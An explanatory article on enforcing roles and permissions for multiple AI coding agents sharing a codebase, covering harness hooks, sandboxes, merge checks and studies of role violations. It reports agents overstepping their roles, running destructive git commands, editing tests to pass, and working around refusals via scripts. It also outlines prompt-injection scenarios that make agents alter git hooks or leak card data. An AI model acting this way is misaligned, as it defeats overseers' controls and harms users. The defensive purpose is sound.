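# Enforcing roles and permissions when several AI agents work on one codebase

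## Several AI agents on one codebase: roles, permissions and where they are checked

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop: it reads files, edits them, runs commands, reads the results and continues until the task seems finished. Developers can set several agents to work on one codebase and give each a role, such as backend developer, test writer or reviewer. A role may be only an instruction in the model's prompt ("you are the reviewer, do not edit files"), or software may also enforce it by blocking the reviewer's edits. The two arrangements look the same until the reviewer tries to edit a file, which only the software would prevent.

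The model only produces output. The harness, the program around the model, turns that output into a changed file. Anthropic describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. OpenAI's Codex is another harness. The harness gives the model a list of tools (read a file, edit a file, run a shell command), and the model replies with a tool call, a structured request to use one of them. The harness carries out the request or refuses it, and sends the result back as new input.

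Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* follows a short session in which a user asks for the failing tests in a file `auth.ts` to be fixed. The model first calls the shell tool to run the tests, and the harness returns three failures. The model asks to read the source file and its tests. It then requests an edit to the source and runs the tests again, and all three pass. Finally it answers in plain text with no tool call, which ends the loop. Every one of those steps went through the harness, which is why the harness is a natural place for a check. (A shell command is a partial exception. The harness sees the command, but not everything the command does once it is running.)

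For larger jobs, one agent can start others, called subagents. A subagent usually has its own prompt and tools, and it reports back when it finishes. The agent or program that divides the work and starts the other agents is called the orchestrator.

The agents combine their work through Git, a version-control system that records a project's history as a series of commits, each a saved set of changes. A branch is a line of commits that can grow without affecting other branches. A merge brings the changes from one branch into another, often the main branch from which the project makes its releases. A worktree is a separate working copy of the files, on its own branch, that shares the repository's history. Two agents in separate worktrees can edit the same file without disturbing each other's unfinished work, though their edits may conflict when merged.

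### Sixty-four agents and one engineer

Bun, a widely used toolkit for running and building JavaScript programs, included 535,496 lines of code in the language Zig until this year. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner, Bun's creator, had Claude port that code to Rust in 11 days in May. He used about 50 workflows, each a scripted loop in which some agents write code and others review it. At the peak, four workflows ran at once, each with 16 agents. The port took 6,778 commits, added about a million lines and would have cost around $165,000 at list prices. Sumner spent most of the time reading the agents' output and having Claude change the loops when something went wrong.

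About two minutes into the full run, one agent ran `git stash`, which sets aside all uncommitted changes in a working copy. Another ran `git stash pop`, which restores them. This was followed by `git reset HEAD --hard`, which discards uncommitted changes. A developer working alone may use these commands routinely, but the agents shared one set of files, so each command affected every agent's unfinished work. A worktree for every agent would have filled the disk, so Sumner had the workflow instruct the agents not to run any Git command except one that commits a specific file. He later split the work across four worktrees, but 16 agents still shared each one.

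That remedy is a written instruction to a model. The work then went ahead, which suggests that the agents mostly obeyed, but doesn't show how often. Review in the port also depended on separate roles. A reviewing agent saw only the changed lines, with none of the author's reasoning, and its job was to find faults but not fix them. Sumner made the last check himself, merging once the whole test suite passed on every platform and he had verified that the tests were really running. Nineteen known regressions still got through, all since fixed. This is Sumner's own account, and he is an interested party. He discloses that he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and that he used a pre-release Anthropic model.

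### A shop with four agents

In a hypothetical example, four AI agents work on the repository of an online shop. The repository has four directories: `api/` holds the server code in Python, `web/` the pages in TypeScript, `infra/` the files that control deployment, and `tests/` the tests.

| Agent | May read | May write | May run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backend agent | `api/`, `tests/` | `api/` | the Python tests |
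| Frontend agent | `web/`, `api/`, `tests/` | `web/` | the TypeScript compiler and the web tests |
| Test writer | `api/`, `web/`, `tests/` | `tests/` | all tests |
| Reviewer | all four directories | nothing | nothing |

The frontend agent reads `api/` to find which requests the server accepts. The reviewer runs no shell commands because they can write to files, as an edit tool can. Only humans write in `infra/`.

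The table applies the principle of least privilege. In their 1975 tutorial paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder state that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Their main reason is that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces the ways privileged programs can affect one another and leaves fewer programs to examine when a privilege is misused.

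That last benefit depends on being able to tell the agents apart. Saltzer and Schroeder call the entity to which a system grants authorizations a "principal" and treat it as the unit of accountability. If all four shop agents run under the developer's own account and commit under the developer's name, the operating system and Git treat them as one principal and cannot distinguish the four rows of the table.

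Each cell is an allowlist, so anything it doesn't list is forbidden. If someone adds a `payments/` directory, no agent can write there until someone changes the table. Mistakes are also easier to notice than with a blocklist, because a missing entry blocks legitimate work and somebody soon complains, instead of silently permitting something that should be forbidden.

A related property is failing closed, which means refusing an action when the check is missing, broken or undecided. If the script that compares file paths crashes, the edit does not happen. Real defaults can be permissive instead. In Anthropic's format for defining subagents, a definition may list the allowed tools, but one without that list inherits every tool available to subagents. The shop's reviewer would therefore have an edit tool if its definition omitted the list.

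The table is a declared role when it is written into a prompt. It becomes an enforced limit when code outside the model applies it, whatever the model outputs. The limit holds only on the routes that this code covers, so a rule for the edit tool may not restrict shell commands.

### Where code can refuse an edit

Suppose the shop has been charging tax twice. The backend agent corrects `api/checkout.py` and runs the tests, and one fails because it still checks for the old, wrong total. The quickest way to make it pass is to change the expected total in `tests/test_checkout.py`, which the backend agent isn't allowed to edit. Code could block that edit at five points between the agent's set-up and the main branch.

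1. **Installation.** An agent's prompt and tools usually come from a definition file, and an installer can reject a bad one before any session starts. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, a single-author preprint, describes an installer that aborts when a file does not match its recorded fingerprint. It also assigns each agent a permission tier and treats any tool outside the tier as an error. A read-only reviewer whose definition lists an edit tool would never reach the harness. The backend agent's definition is in order, so nothing stops here.

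2. **The offer of tools.** The harness presents the model with the tools on that agent's list. The reviewer has no edit tool to call. The backend agent needs one for `api/`, and the same tool can open files in `tests/`, so the edit is still possible.

3. **The moment before the call runs.** By now the harness knows the tool and the exact path. Claude Code compares the call with its permission rules in the order deny, ask, allow, and the first match decides. A hook, which is a script that the harness runs at this moment, can block the call as well. A rule against edits under `tests/` stops the backend agent here. The model gets a rejection message as the result of its call and, according to Anthropic, typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed.

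4. **The operating system.** The different approach may be a three-line Python script that opens the test file and writes in the new number. A rule in the harness sees only a request to run Python, which the backend agent needs for its tests. The operating system sees the write itself. A sandbox, meaning limits that the operating system puts on the files and network a process can reach, can refuse it there. Anthropic treats sandboxing as a layer separate from permission rules, and this case shows why one cannot stand in for the other.

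5. **The merge.** The backend agent's commits sit on a branch until a person or a program merges them. A check at this point can list the changed files and compare them with the table. Passing tests are no help, since the altered test now passes. Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, argues for checking authorization again immediately before the merge, against the exact commit, because an approval can be genuine and still belong to an earlier version. If the backend agent adds a commit after the review, the reviewer has not approved that commit. Koch's paper is also a single-author preprint, and it offers a design without claiming to show that the design works better in production.

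Harnesses differ in how many of these points they offer, and the two preprints describe them differently. In June, Madatha credited Claude Code with a tool list that takes effect at the start of a session and with hooks before each call, and found no runtime enforcement in Codex or Windsurf. Koch, whose review closed on 23 September 2026, lists sandboxing, permission profiles, approvals and hooks for Codex, and hooks for Windsurf. They differ partly because Madatha looks at whether a harness enforces an agent's own definition file, while Koch looks at which controls the product has at all. Some of the difference may also be due to age, since Madatha warns that the formats change quickly. A team that copies a role file from one harness to another may find that the new harness does not enforce the limits in the file.

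Some edits pass all five points even though nobody asked for them. Suppose the backend agent fixes the tax and then also rewrites the discount rules. Every write is in `api/`, where the agent is allowed to write, so only someone who later compares the log with the task will see the problem. The same is true of an agent that keeps trying new routes after repeated refusals, because each attempt looks trivial by itself.

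Madatha's system automates part of that comparison. The agent registers each file it touches under one of the task's requirements, and a later check flags any changed file that no requirement lists. Madatha concedes that leaving the registering to the agent is a weakness. If the agent registers nothing, the check raises a flag, but only after the edit has landed. If it registers the discount file under the tax requirement, the check presumably raises no flag. Even with a complete log, somebody still has to know what the agent was supposed to do, because, as Koch points out, a trace can show what happened without proving that the outcome was acceptable.

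### Accidents, interference and misled agents

Restrictions on agents address three harms, and a restriction that works against one of them can be useless against another.

The altered test is an accident that happened because the agent took a short route to a passing run. A clear sentence in the prompt may well prevent most edits of this kind. An enforced limit is meant to block the rest, including cases the prompt's author did not think of.

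Interference occurs when agents damage each other's work while doing permitted things, as happened in the Bun port. Directory rules prevent it when roles do not overlap, as with the shop's frontend and backend agents, but not when two backend agents are both allowed to work in `api/`. Separate worktrees keep those two from overwriting each other's unfinished files and postpone any conflict between their changes until the merge.

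The third harm comes from hostile text that may be among the large amount agents read. Prompt injection is Anthropic's term for instructions that someone has planted in a file, web page or tool result to redirect the model. Madatha's threat model includes a developer who opens a third-party repository whose comments or instruction files contain text aimed at agents with shell access. An attacker might use such text to try to make an agent change Git's hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically at events such as a commit. Anyone who redirects those hooks can get code to run on the developer's machine.

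Madatha's design handles this with both a "must not" in the agent's prompt and a pattern match that screens commands before they run. The prompt line is weaker because it reaches the model as text, just as the planted instruction does, and the model could follow either. The pattern match checks only the command, so persuading the model doesn't change the result, although a command written in an unexpected way might get through.

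In the shop, if code enforces the permissions table, the frontend agent cannot copy credentials out of `infra/` even if it follows a planted comment with instructions to do so, because it cannot read that directory. But the table does allow the agent to edit a page in `web/`, so path rules won't stop it from following a comment with instructions to make that page send customers' card numbers to a stranger's server. The reviewer has to catch that change in the diff.

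## Roles declared in prompts and configuration files

A declared role usually consists of a name, a purpose, some duties and some prohibitions. A developer who runs the shop's agents in Claude Code could put all of these for the reviewer into one agent definition file:

```
---
name: reviewer
description: Reviews changes to the shop before anyone merges them
tools: Read, Grep, Glob
---
You are the code reviewer for an online shop.
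List every fault in the changed files, most serious first.
For each fault, name the file and line and suggest a fix.
Do not edit files. Leave every fix to the agent that wrote the code.
```

The `tools` line is an allowlist for the harness, which offers the reviewer one tool for reading and two for searching. Everything below the second dashed line goes to the model as text. The file therefore restricts editing twice, by leaving `Edit` off the allowlist and by including a sentence that tells the reviewer not to edit. A colleague could easily remove the first restriction by adding `Edit` to the `tools` line so that the reviewer can correct typos, which would leave only the sentence in the prompt.

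Some of the places where a role can be declared accept only prose. CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code loads at the start of every session, and AGENTS.md, which Codex reads, are prose files that apply to a whole project. An orchestrator can also invent a role as it works and describe it in the message that starts a subagent. These descriptions can be quite exact. In Madatha's design, the prompt for the Git operations agent forbids `git config` and tells the agent to run branch commands as separate steps and never chain them into one line.

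### From the file to the model

The harness adds the role to the model's input, though not always in the same place. *A Practical Guide to Claude Code Memory*, a third-party blog post based partly on an inspection of the program's binary, reports that the contents of CLAUDE.md arrive as a user message after the system prompt (the instructions that open the model's input), alongside tool results and the conversation so far. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* describes another option, output styles, which go into the system prompt, and suggests them for significant changes of role. If the reviewer runs as a subagent, only its final message returns to the main session, so the orchestrator may not learn that the reviewer edited a file.

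Wherever a role is declared, the model receives it in one long text with the task and the project's files. An instruction such as "Do not edit files" can only make an edit less likely, because neither the harness's permission rules nor any other part of the loop checks tool calls against it. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude treats CLAUDE.md as "context, not enforced configuration". Anthropic recommends a hook for developers who need to block an action. It also recommends specific, concise instructions because Claude follows them more consistently.

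*When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) cites evidence that deleting one sentence about an agent's scope raised its rate of out-of-scope actions from 0 to 17.1%. But a developer who writes such a sentence gets no sign of whether anything besides the model will apply it, which is why Yan calls CLAUDE.md a "write-only channel".

Yan tested whether developers could move their prohibitions into the harness's settings, using the security rules in 481 public CLAUDE.md files. A program picked out 4,661 segments (lines or sentences) with words such as "must" or "never". Yan then used a language model to class 870 of them as security rules and to judge whether Claude Code has a documented built-in control that covers each whole rule without extra code. Two security practitioners checked a sample of 180 segments. By the strictest standard, 4.4% of the rules had such a control, and by looser ones up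 to about 16% did. For example, a deny rule can enforce "Do not run rails credentials" by matching that command, but no built-in control covers "Never commit secrets or tokens", because the controls match commands and paths and cannot look for secrets inside a commit.

Yan's preprint has a single author, and its extraction method found only about two-thirds of the security rules a human reader found in a sample of the files. The preprint also leaves out hooks because somebody has to write code for them, although they would cover more of the rules. A reviewer's ban on editing is probably one of the easier rules to convert, since the harness can detect an edit. A rule such as "Do not change anything the task doesn't require" is much harder, because somebody has to judge what the task requires.

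### What public repositories declare

Madatha also measured how often developers declare permissions at all. The June 2026 study covers 10,008 public GitHub repositories. It includes 6,145 agent configuration files, made up of CLAUDE.md files, everything in `.claude` directories, and the instruction files for Cursor and GitHub Copilot. It compares these with 24,436 continuous integration (CI) workflows, which are files that specify what GitHub runs automatically, such as the tests after each change. A pattern-matching program found declared permissions in 33% of the workflows and in 31 agent files, or 0.5%.

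That contrast is striking, but the second number is weak. Workflow files have a standard `permissions` block, whereas each harness has its own syntax for agents. Madatha removed six false matches by hand and calls the result indicative, since a few more errors in either direction would shift it a good deal. (The preprint is also inconsistent about how many matches there were before the removal. It gives 19 in one place and 37 in another, and only 37 fits the final count of 31.)

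The rate also depends on whether files or repositories are counted. The 6,145 agent files come from only 846 of the repositories, about seven each, and many are prose files where nobody would expect a permission list. Even if every one of those repositories had declared its permissions in exactly one file, the rate by file would have been only 14%. But the 31 files that do declare permissions can belong to at most 31 repositories, which is under 4% of the 846, so the rate is less extreme when counted by repository, though still low.

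An agent's permissions may be set outside its prompt files. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) shows in an appendix how to restrict Claude Code in a research project using a separate file, `.claude/settings.json`. The file's `allow` list covers shell commands, reading and editing. Its `deny` list covers web searches, the download programs `curl` and `wget`, and reading the user's SSH keys. An agent in such a project runs under enforced limits even if its prompt files don't mention any.

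Madatha's study would have collected that settings file if someone had committed it, because it is in the `.claude` directory. It is unclear from the preprint whether the program could recognize `allow` and `deny` lists in that format. The study did not collect AGENTS.md, and settings in a developer's home directory never reach the repository. So the true share of agents that work under some restriction is probably higher than 0.5%, but how much higher can't be determined from the study.

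The firmest result in Madatha's study is that 10.1% of the files it collected were exact duplicates of a file in another repository, after an adjustment for forks (GitHub's copies of whole repositories). Madatha takes this as evidence that agent configurations circulate as shared components that nobody declares or tracks. That would matter for roles, because a copied prohibition may name directories that the new project doesn't have. But the 10.1% is a share of about 30,581 files, which include CI workflows as well as agent files, so the rate for agent files alone could be higher or lower.

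Developers also don't seem to revise agent files much. About 58% had exactly one commit. Much of that is because the files are newer, with a median age of four months against 17 for the workflows. Per month of existence, the gap shrinks to a median of 0.4 commits for agent files against 0.6 for workflows.

### How often agents leave their roles

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) lists this failure as "disobey role specification" in MAST, its taxonomy of multi-agent failures. The taxonomy is based on more than 1,600 execution traces from seven frameworks (Maliha, Pramanik and Jha, *ATC*, 2026). *EDGE* (Hou, Pitre et al., 2026) tested how well language models could label the types of failure in MAST traces, and most did badly. GPT-oss-120B, for example, had an F1 score of 17.8 out of 100 (both missed failures and false alarms lower the score). Hints about which errors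 tend to follow which raised it to 27.2. A team that relies on a model to find role violations in the logs afterwards should expect it to miss many.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured role violations directly in *Mind Your Own Role*. By their definition, an agent oversteps its role if its output includes behavior covered by the responsibilities in another role's instruction. For example, a reviewer can suggest a fix but oversteps by writing the fixed code. Because the definition depends on the other roles, the shop's backend agent would not overstep by editing `infra/`, which belongs to no agent, although the edit would break the permissions table.

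ChatDev and MetaGPT are two systems in which language models play the staff of a software company. In tests of both, each role had only its usual written instruction. The rates below give the share of tasks in which a role overstepped at least once, out of 2,000 programming tasks run with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

| System | Role | Tasks with overstepping |
|---|---|---|
| ChatDev | Chief executive | 35.7% |
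| ChatDev | Chief product officer | 31.9% |
| ChatDev | Code reviewer | 18.5% |
| ChatDev | Programmer | 1.4% |
| ChatDev | Chief technology officer | 1.2% |
| ChatDev | Test engineer | 0.7% |
| MetaGPT | Product manager | 19.2% |
| MetaGPT | Project manager | 15.7% |
| MetaGPT | QA engineer | 2.1% |
| MetaGPT | Architect | 0.9% |
| MetaGPT | Engineer | 0.6% |

The agents that write the code almost never left their roles. Agents with other jobs may end up writing code because the whole conversation is heading towards a finished program. The study doesn't test this explanation, and the architect and the chief technology officer don't fit it well. The code reviewer, a role that many real teams of coding agents include, overstepped in nearly one task in five.

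GPT-4o classified whether each output overstepped the agent's role. Its classifications matched hand labels for a sample of outputs in 96% to 100% of cases, depending on the role. This agreement is much higher than in the MAST results, presumably because GPT-4o had a narrow question to answer and was given the definitions of all the roles.

Yang and colleagues then tried a stronger written instruction. They reminded each role that often overstepped to keep to its responsibilities, and gave it one example of staying in role and one of overstepping. On a separate set of 1,200 tasks, this cut the share of tasks with overstepping from 42.7% to 25.9% in ChatDev with Qwen, and from 25.3% to 18.8% in MetaGPT with the similarly small Llama-3.1-8B. The reminder takes almost no effort to add and is worth including, but it doesn't prevent all overstepping.

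These percentages are not reliable estimates for the models developers now use for coding, because both models date from 2024 and have 7 or 8 billion parameters. In the same study, the rate fell as model size increased, from 55.9% for the smallest model mentioned to 35.8% for one with 14 billion parameters. Much larger models may do far better, but the study has no data on them.

Maliha and colleagues offer a second estimate, from teams of ten or twelve agents, with five or more model families in some teams. When these agents had only their role prompts, an automated judge found 27% to 36% of turns inconsistent with the assigned role, depending on the team and the benchmark. This study counts turns and the other counts whole tasks, so the similarity of their numbers is partly coincidence, but both find that agents with only a role prompt often leave their roles.

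### Steering the model's activations

If the written instruction is too weak, one remedy is to strengthen its effect inside the model. As a language model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. Yang and colleagues ran the same tasks with and without the role instruction and recorded the activations at one layer. The average difference between the two sets of activations is a steering vector, which is roughly the direction in which the instruction shifts them.

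Adding that vector all the time would disturb an agent that is already in role. So they also trained a detector, a simple classifier that reads the current activations and estimates the probability that the agent is overstepping. At each step of the output, the method changes the activations *h* as follows:

*h*′ = *h* + *α* · *p* · *v*

*v* is the steering vector for the role, *p* is the detector's probability and *α* sets the overall strength, which was 1.2 for Qwen. For a reviewer, a probability of 0.05 adds 0.06 times the vector, which has little effect, while a probability of 0.9 adds 1.08 times the vector. In one example, a reviewer finished its comments and then wrote a new version of the program. The detector's probability began to rise before the first line of code appeared, early enough for steering to change what followed.

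| Method | ChatDev with Qwen | MetaGPT with Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Role instruction only | 42.7% | 25.3% |
| Reminder with two examples | 25.9% | 18.8% |
| Judge checks each response, agent rewrites | 15.3% | 15.3% |
| Fine-tuning on examples of staying in role | 11.5% | 19.3% |
| Steering | 7.8% | 7.8% |

The figures are again shares of tasks with at least one overstep. Steering also raised the software's quality score by 10% to 11% over the role instruction alone and cut the time per task by about a third. This is better evidence that overstepping does harm than the study's other comparison, in which tasks with overstepping scored about 21% lower. In that comparison, difficult tasks could have caused both the overstepping and the low scores. Constant steering reduced overstepping further, to 5.9% in ChatDev, but sometimes turned sound output into nonsense.

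The obstacle for most teams is that steering requires reading and changing a model's activations while it runs, which is possible with open models but not through the usual interfaces to Claude or GPT models. The detector also needs recorded examples of overstepping for every role, so a team that creates a new role has to let agents overstep it for a while to collect them. Even with steering, agents overstepped their roles in about 93 of the 1,200 ChatDev tasks.

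### Scoring and rewriting messages

Agent Trajectory Control (ATC) works on each message that an agent proposes to send to the others, and doesn't need access to the model. An encoder turns the message into a vector, and each role has its own subspace, a set of directions built from the role's description and examples of staying in role. ATC then adds up four measures of how far the message departs from the role. Maliha and colleagues call this total role-drift energy.

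| Measure | What raises it | Weight | Mean, turns in role | Mean, drifted turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-role deviation | The part of the vector outside the role's own subspace | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Cross-role leakage | The part of the vector inside the other roles' subspaces | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| Linguistic violation | Acts the role may not perform, such as delegating or executing | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
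| Logical violation | Forbidden behavior, or required behavior that is missing | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.36 | 1.47 |

The means come from a pilot analysis in which Maliha and colleagues labeled turns with a fixed rubric. In that sample, the first two measures tended to rise together (a correlation of 0.76), so agents that left their own role were often moving into another agent's, like the reviewer who starts programming.

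To correct a message, ATC searches the role's subspace for a vector close to the message's original vector. It penalizes overlap with other roles only mildly, because roles legitimately share some activities, such as reasoning about evidence. A version that forbade all overlap did worse. The new vector guides a rewrite, and ATC scores the result again. In one example, a retrieval agent was about to announce that a contract needed the finance lead's approval. Its job was to supply evidence, so ATC removed the unsupported conclusion.

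The largest gains came in the team of twelve agents. On a benchmark of office workflows, the task success rate was 59.2% with role prompts alone, 66.8% with a fixed order of work and 76.4% with ATC. Repeating the role in a field on every message raised it to only 62.9%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues from GitHub, the team solved 30.7% with role prompts, 36.4% with the fixed order and 44.2% with ATC. ATC took about 14% more time per workflow task than the fixed order.

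Task success is the paper's most useful result because ATC doesn't optimize it directly. Drift energy also fell, from 0.41 with role prompts to 0.11 with ATC, but ATC is designed to reduce it. The share of turns in role rose from 67.4% to 93.5%, according to an automated judge that Maliha and colleagues acknowledge may be biased. All figures are averages of three runs.

None of this stops an agent from writing to a file. Maliha and colleagues contrast ATC, which repairs messages, with systems that block an agent's actions. In a coding harness, an agent may make many tool calls before it sends a message to anyone. If the shop's reviewer did have an edit tool, it could change `api/checkout.py` and then report, "I corrected the rounding." ATC might classify this as the backend agent's work and rewrite the message as "The rounding needs correcting." The message would then fit the reviewer's role,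 but the file would still be changed. The other agents would be worse informed because the rewrite would have removed the only mention of the edit.

A team could apply the same score to tool calls before the harness runs them, since the paper's definition of a proposed output includes actions. The team would need to add a rule for calls that still score badly after the rewrite, because the published algorithm adds the second score to a running total and releases the output whatever the score is. Steering has a similar gap. It makes forbidden calls less likely, but the harness still runs any that the model produces.

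## Restricting an agent's tools and what it passes on to other agents

A harness can leave a tool off the list it gives the model, or it can include the tool and block some of the calls. The shop's reviewer never has to edit a file, so the harness can leave out the edit tool. The backend agent needs that tool for `api/`, so the harness has to include it and block any call that names a file in `tests/`.

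Leaving a tool out is more reliable because the harness has no path or command to interpret. If the model requests the missing tool anyway, Claude Code rejects the request, according to Madatha. It also shortens the model's input a little, because the harness has to describe each tool it offers. But this method works only on whole tools, and it leaves less evidence. Someone reading the logs can count how often the backend agent tried to edit a test, but not how often the reviewer would have edited something if it had the tool.

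Refusing individual calls is more precise, but it requires a rule to identify which calls to refuse. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* describes an agent that may query a database but not change it. The agent has the shell tool, and a hook blocks any command that contains a word such as `INSERT` or `DELETE`. The hook would miss the same statement inside a script file, just as a rule against editing tests misses a Python script that edits them.

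### The reviewer's definition, field by field

In the reviewer's earlier definition file, the `tools` line was the only enforced limit, and a colleague could undo it by adding one word. This version is harder to loosen by accident:

```
---
name: reviewer
description: Reviews changes to the shop before anyone merges them
tools: Read, Grep, Glob
disallowedTools: Edit, Write, NotebookEdit, Bash, PowerShell, Agent, SendMessage, mcp__*
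permissionMode: dontAsk
---
```

The prompt follows as before. Claude Code applies `disallowedTools` first and then selects the entries in `tools` from what is left, so a tool listed in both is unavailable. If the colleague now adds `Edit` to the `tools` line, the reviewer still can't edit. The last entry removes every tool provided through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside services such as GitHub.

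Only `name` and `description` are compulsory. The other fields have defaults, and some have exceptions that a developer could easily overlook.

| Field | If the definition omits it | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| `tools` | The agent gets every tool available to subagents | Claude Code withholds a few tools from all subagents, and more from those that run in the background |
| `disallowedTools` | Claude Code removes nothing further | An entry for one command, such as `Bash(git push *)`, removes the whole shell tool |
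| `permissionMode` | The agent runs in the main conversation's mode | Most modes of the main conversation override the field |
| `hooks` | Only hooks from settings files and plugins apply | Until the user trusts the project folder, Claude Code skips these hooks but still runs the agent |
| `mcpServers` | The agent can use the main conversation's MCP tools | The field can give an agent tools that the main conversation lacks |
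| `memory` | The agent keeps no notes between sessions | Setting it turns on `Read`, `Write` and `Edit` |

A developer can block only `git push` by adding a deny rule to the settings, but the rule applies to the main conversation and every subagent. To restrict just one agent, the developer has to add a hook to that agent's definition. Claude Code ignores `hooks`, `mcpServers` and `permissionMode` in agents that come from a plugin, so a definition may lose some of its limits when a team distributes it in a plugin.

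The permission mode determines what happens to a call that Claude Code would otherwise ask the user about. In `dontAsk` mode, Claude Code refuses the call. But if the developer has set the main conversation to accept file edits automatically (`acceptEdits`), every subagent runs in that mode too, and the reviewer's `dontAsk` has no effect. A subagent whose definition sets `acceptEdits` can edit files in the working directory without asking, even if the main conversation requires approval for each edit.

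A spelling mistake can stop an agent from starting or give it too many tools. If every entry in the `tools` list is misspelled, Claude Code usually refuses to start the agent. If the field name is misspelled, for example as `tool`, Claude Code ignores the line without reporting an error, and the agent gets every tool except those removed elsewhere. In the version above, `disallowedTools` would still remove the edit and shell tools, but not `Monitor`, which can also run commands, because the list doesn't name it.

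When several agent definitions share a name, Claude Code uses the organization's first, then one given on the command line, then the project's, then the developer's own, and finally a plugin's. A developer's personal `reviewer` therefore can't replace the project's. But if Claude Code can't parse the header of the project's file, it skips the file without reporting this in the session, and presumably uses the personal definition instead. If two files in the same directory define agents with the same name, which one loads depends on the order in which the file system lists them, so two developers could be running different reviewers.

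Two fields in Anthropic's reviewer examples would break the shop's rules. One example sets `memory` so that the reviewer can record recurring faults. This also gives the reviewer edit tools, which it can use to change code unless another rule confines them to the memory directory. The other example, which Anthropic describes as read-only, includes the shell tool so that the reviewer can run `git diff` to see which lines have changed, but a shell can also write files. The shop's reviewer therefore can't have the shell. It gets only a snapshot of the repository's status when it starts, which lists the changed files but not the changed lines, so the orchestrator would have to put the diff in the task message or save it where the reviewer can read it.

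The `Agent` tool lets an agent start others. Writing `Agent(verifier)` in the reviewer's `tools` line limits it to starting an agent called `verifier`, but only if the reviewer runs the main session. If the reviewer is a subagent, Claude Code ignores the name in parentheses, and the reviewer can start any agent that the settings don't block for the whole session.

### Permission tiers

The installer that rejects any tool outside an agent's permission tier belongs to Madatha's reference implementation, Rel(AI)Build, which has five tiers.

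| Tier | Meant for | Access to files | Shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readonly` | Exploring and reviewing | Reading and searching | No |
| `scribe` | Scanners and documentation writers | Reading, and writing within declared paths | No |
| `operations` | Git, CI and deployment | Reading and writing | Yes |
| `specialist` | Coding and analysis | Reading and writing | Yes |
| `orchestrator` | Coordinating the other agents | Unrestricted | Yes |

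The shop's reviewer belongs in `readonly`. The test writer is harder to place. It should write only in `tests/`, which suggests `scribe`, but it also has to run the tests, and a scribe has no shell. As a `specialist` it would have a shell but no path limit, because the published path check applies only to scribes. The backend and frontend agents have the same problem. The tiers therefore separate the reviewer from the agents that write code, but they don't keep those agents out of each other's directories.

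Rel(AI)Build checks the tier when it installs a definition or converts it into the format of one of seven harnesses. If a colleague edits the installed file a week later, the harness simply reads the new version. Whether anything blocks a forbidden call while the agent runs also depends on the harness. This is how Madatha compared them in June:

| Harness | Limits from an agent's definition while it runs |
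|---|---|
| Claude Code | A tool allowlist from the start of the session, and hooks before calls |
| Cursor | Rules that apply to certain file patterns, and a hook before shell commands |
| GitHub Copilot in VS Code | None, although the definition can list tools |
| Aider | None |
| Codex | None |
| Windsurf, OpenCode and Kiro | Little or none |

The entry for Claude Code still holds, with the exceptions above, but the entry for Codex needs correcting. Madatha lists only AGENTS.md as Codex's configuration file, but Codex also accepts a separate file for each custom agent. *Codex CLI Custom Agent Definitions* (Vaughan, 2026) had already described these files in April. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, each file must include a name, a description and instructions. It can also set `sandbox_mode`, which limits what the agent's commands may write. If the file omits this setting, the agent inherits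 it from the parent session. The shop's reviewer could therefore be read-only in Codex while its backend agent can write files.

Codex also has permission profiles, a newer feature still in beta. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a profile as a named set of rules for file and network access, selected with the `default_permissions` setting. It is unclear whether two subagents in one session can have different profiles. A custom agent's file can override the same settings as a session's configuration, which suggests that they can, but the optional fields OpenAI names for that file include `sandbox_mode` and not `default_permissions`.

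If `sandbox_mode` appears in any configuration file that Codex loads, Codex uses the older sandbox settings instead of the profile, unless an administrator has imposed a list of allowed profiles. A developer who sets `sandbox_mode` to make the reviewer read-only might therefore remove the profile's other rules for that agent, such as a ban on reading `.env` files, which often contain passwords.

### What a narrower set of tools costs

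In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) tested whether giving an agent fewer tools makes its work worse or more expensive. They ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5, each with three sets of tools: its normal set, a shell with tools for reading and searching but not editing, and a single tool called `execute_code`, which runs Python or shell code in a session that keeps its state between calls.

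The agents attempted 93 computation tasks that the researchers wrote and 100 real software issues from SWE-bench. They attempted each one three times with each set of tools. The table compares `execute_code` with the cheaper of the other two sets.

| Tasks | Agent | Change in cost | Change in pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Claude Code | −24.6% | None |
| Computation | Codex | −6.7% | +2.5 points |
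| Software issues | Claude Code | +14.4% | −1.7 points |
| Software issues | Codex | −19.9% | +0.3 points |

Only the savings of 24.6% and 19.9% are statistically significant. No difference in pass rate is significant, so the agents solved about as many tasks with one tool as with many.

Codex saved money on the software issues partly by combining several lookups in one script and printing less. With the normal tools, a broad search could return about 40,000 characters for the model to read. Claude Code didn't combine calls, and it had to write a script for every edit instead of using a short edit command. Its output grew by about 40%. Much of its extra cost came from issues it failed to solve. On the issues it usually solved with all three sets of tools, the difference in cost shrank to 4.1%, which could be chance.

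Removing tools doesn't by itself save money. Of the three tool sets, the one with a shell but no edit tools was the most expensive for Codex on the software issues, costing 4.8% more than the normal set.

Claude Code enforced the restrictions by disabling tools at startup. Codex had no way to disable `apply_patch`, its file-editing tool, so Yang and colleagues could only tell the model in the prompt not to use it. Logs from the software issues show 344 edit events with the normal tools, seven with the shell set and four with `execute_code`. The model complied much better than the small models in ChatDev and MetaGPT did. But the instruction was easy to follow, because the model could make the same edit through the shell or a script. The result is weak evidence of whether a reviewer obeys when the prompt forbids every way of editing.

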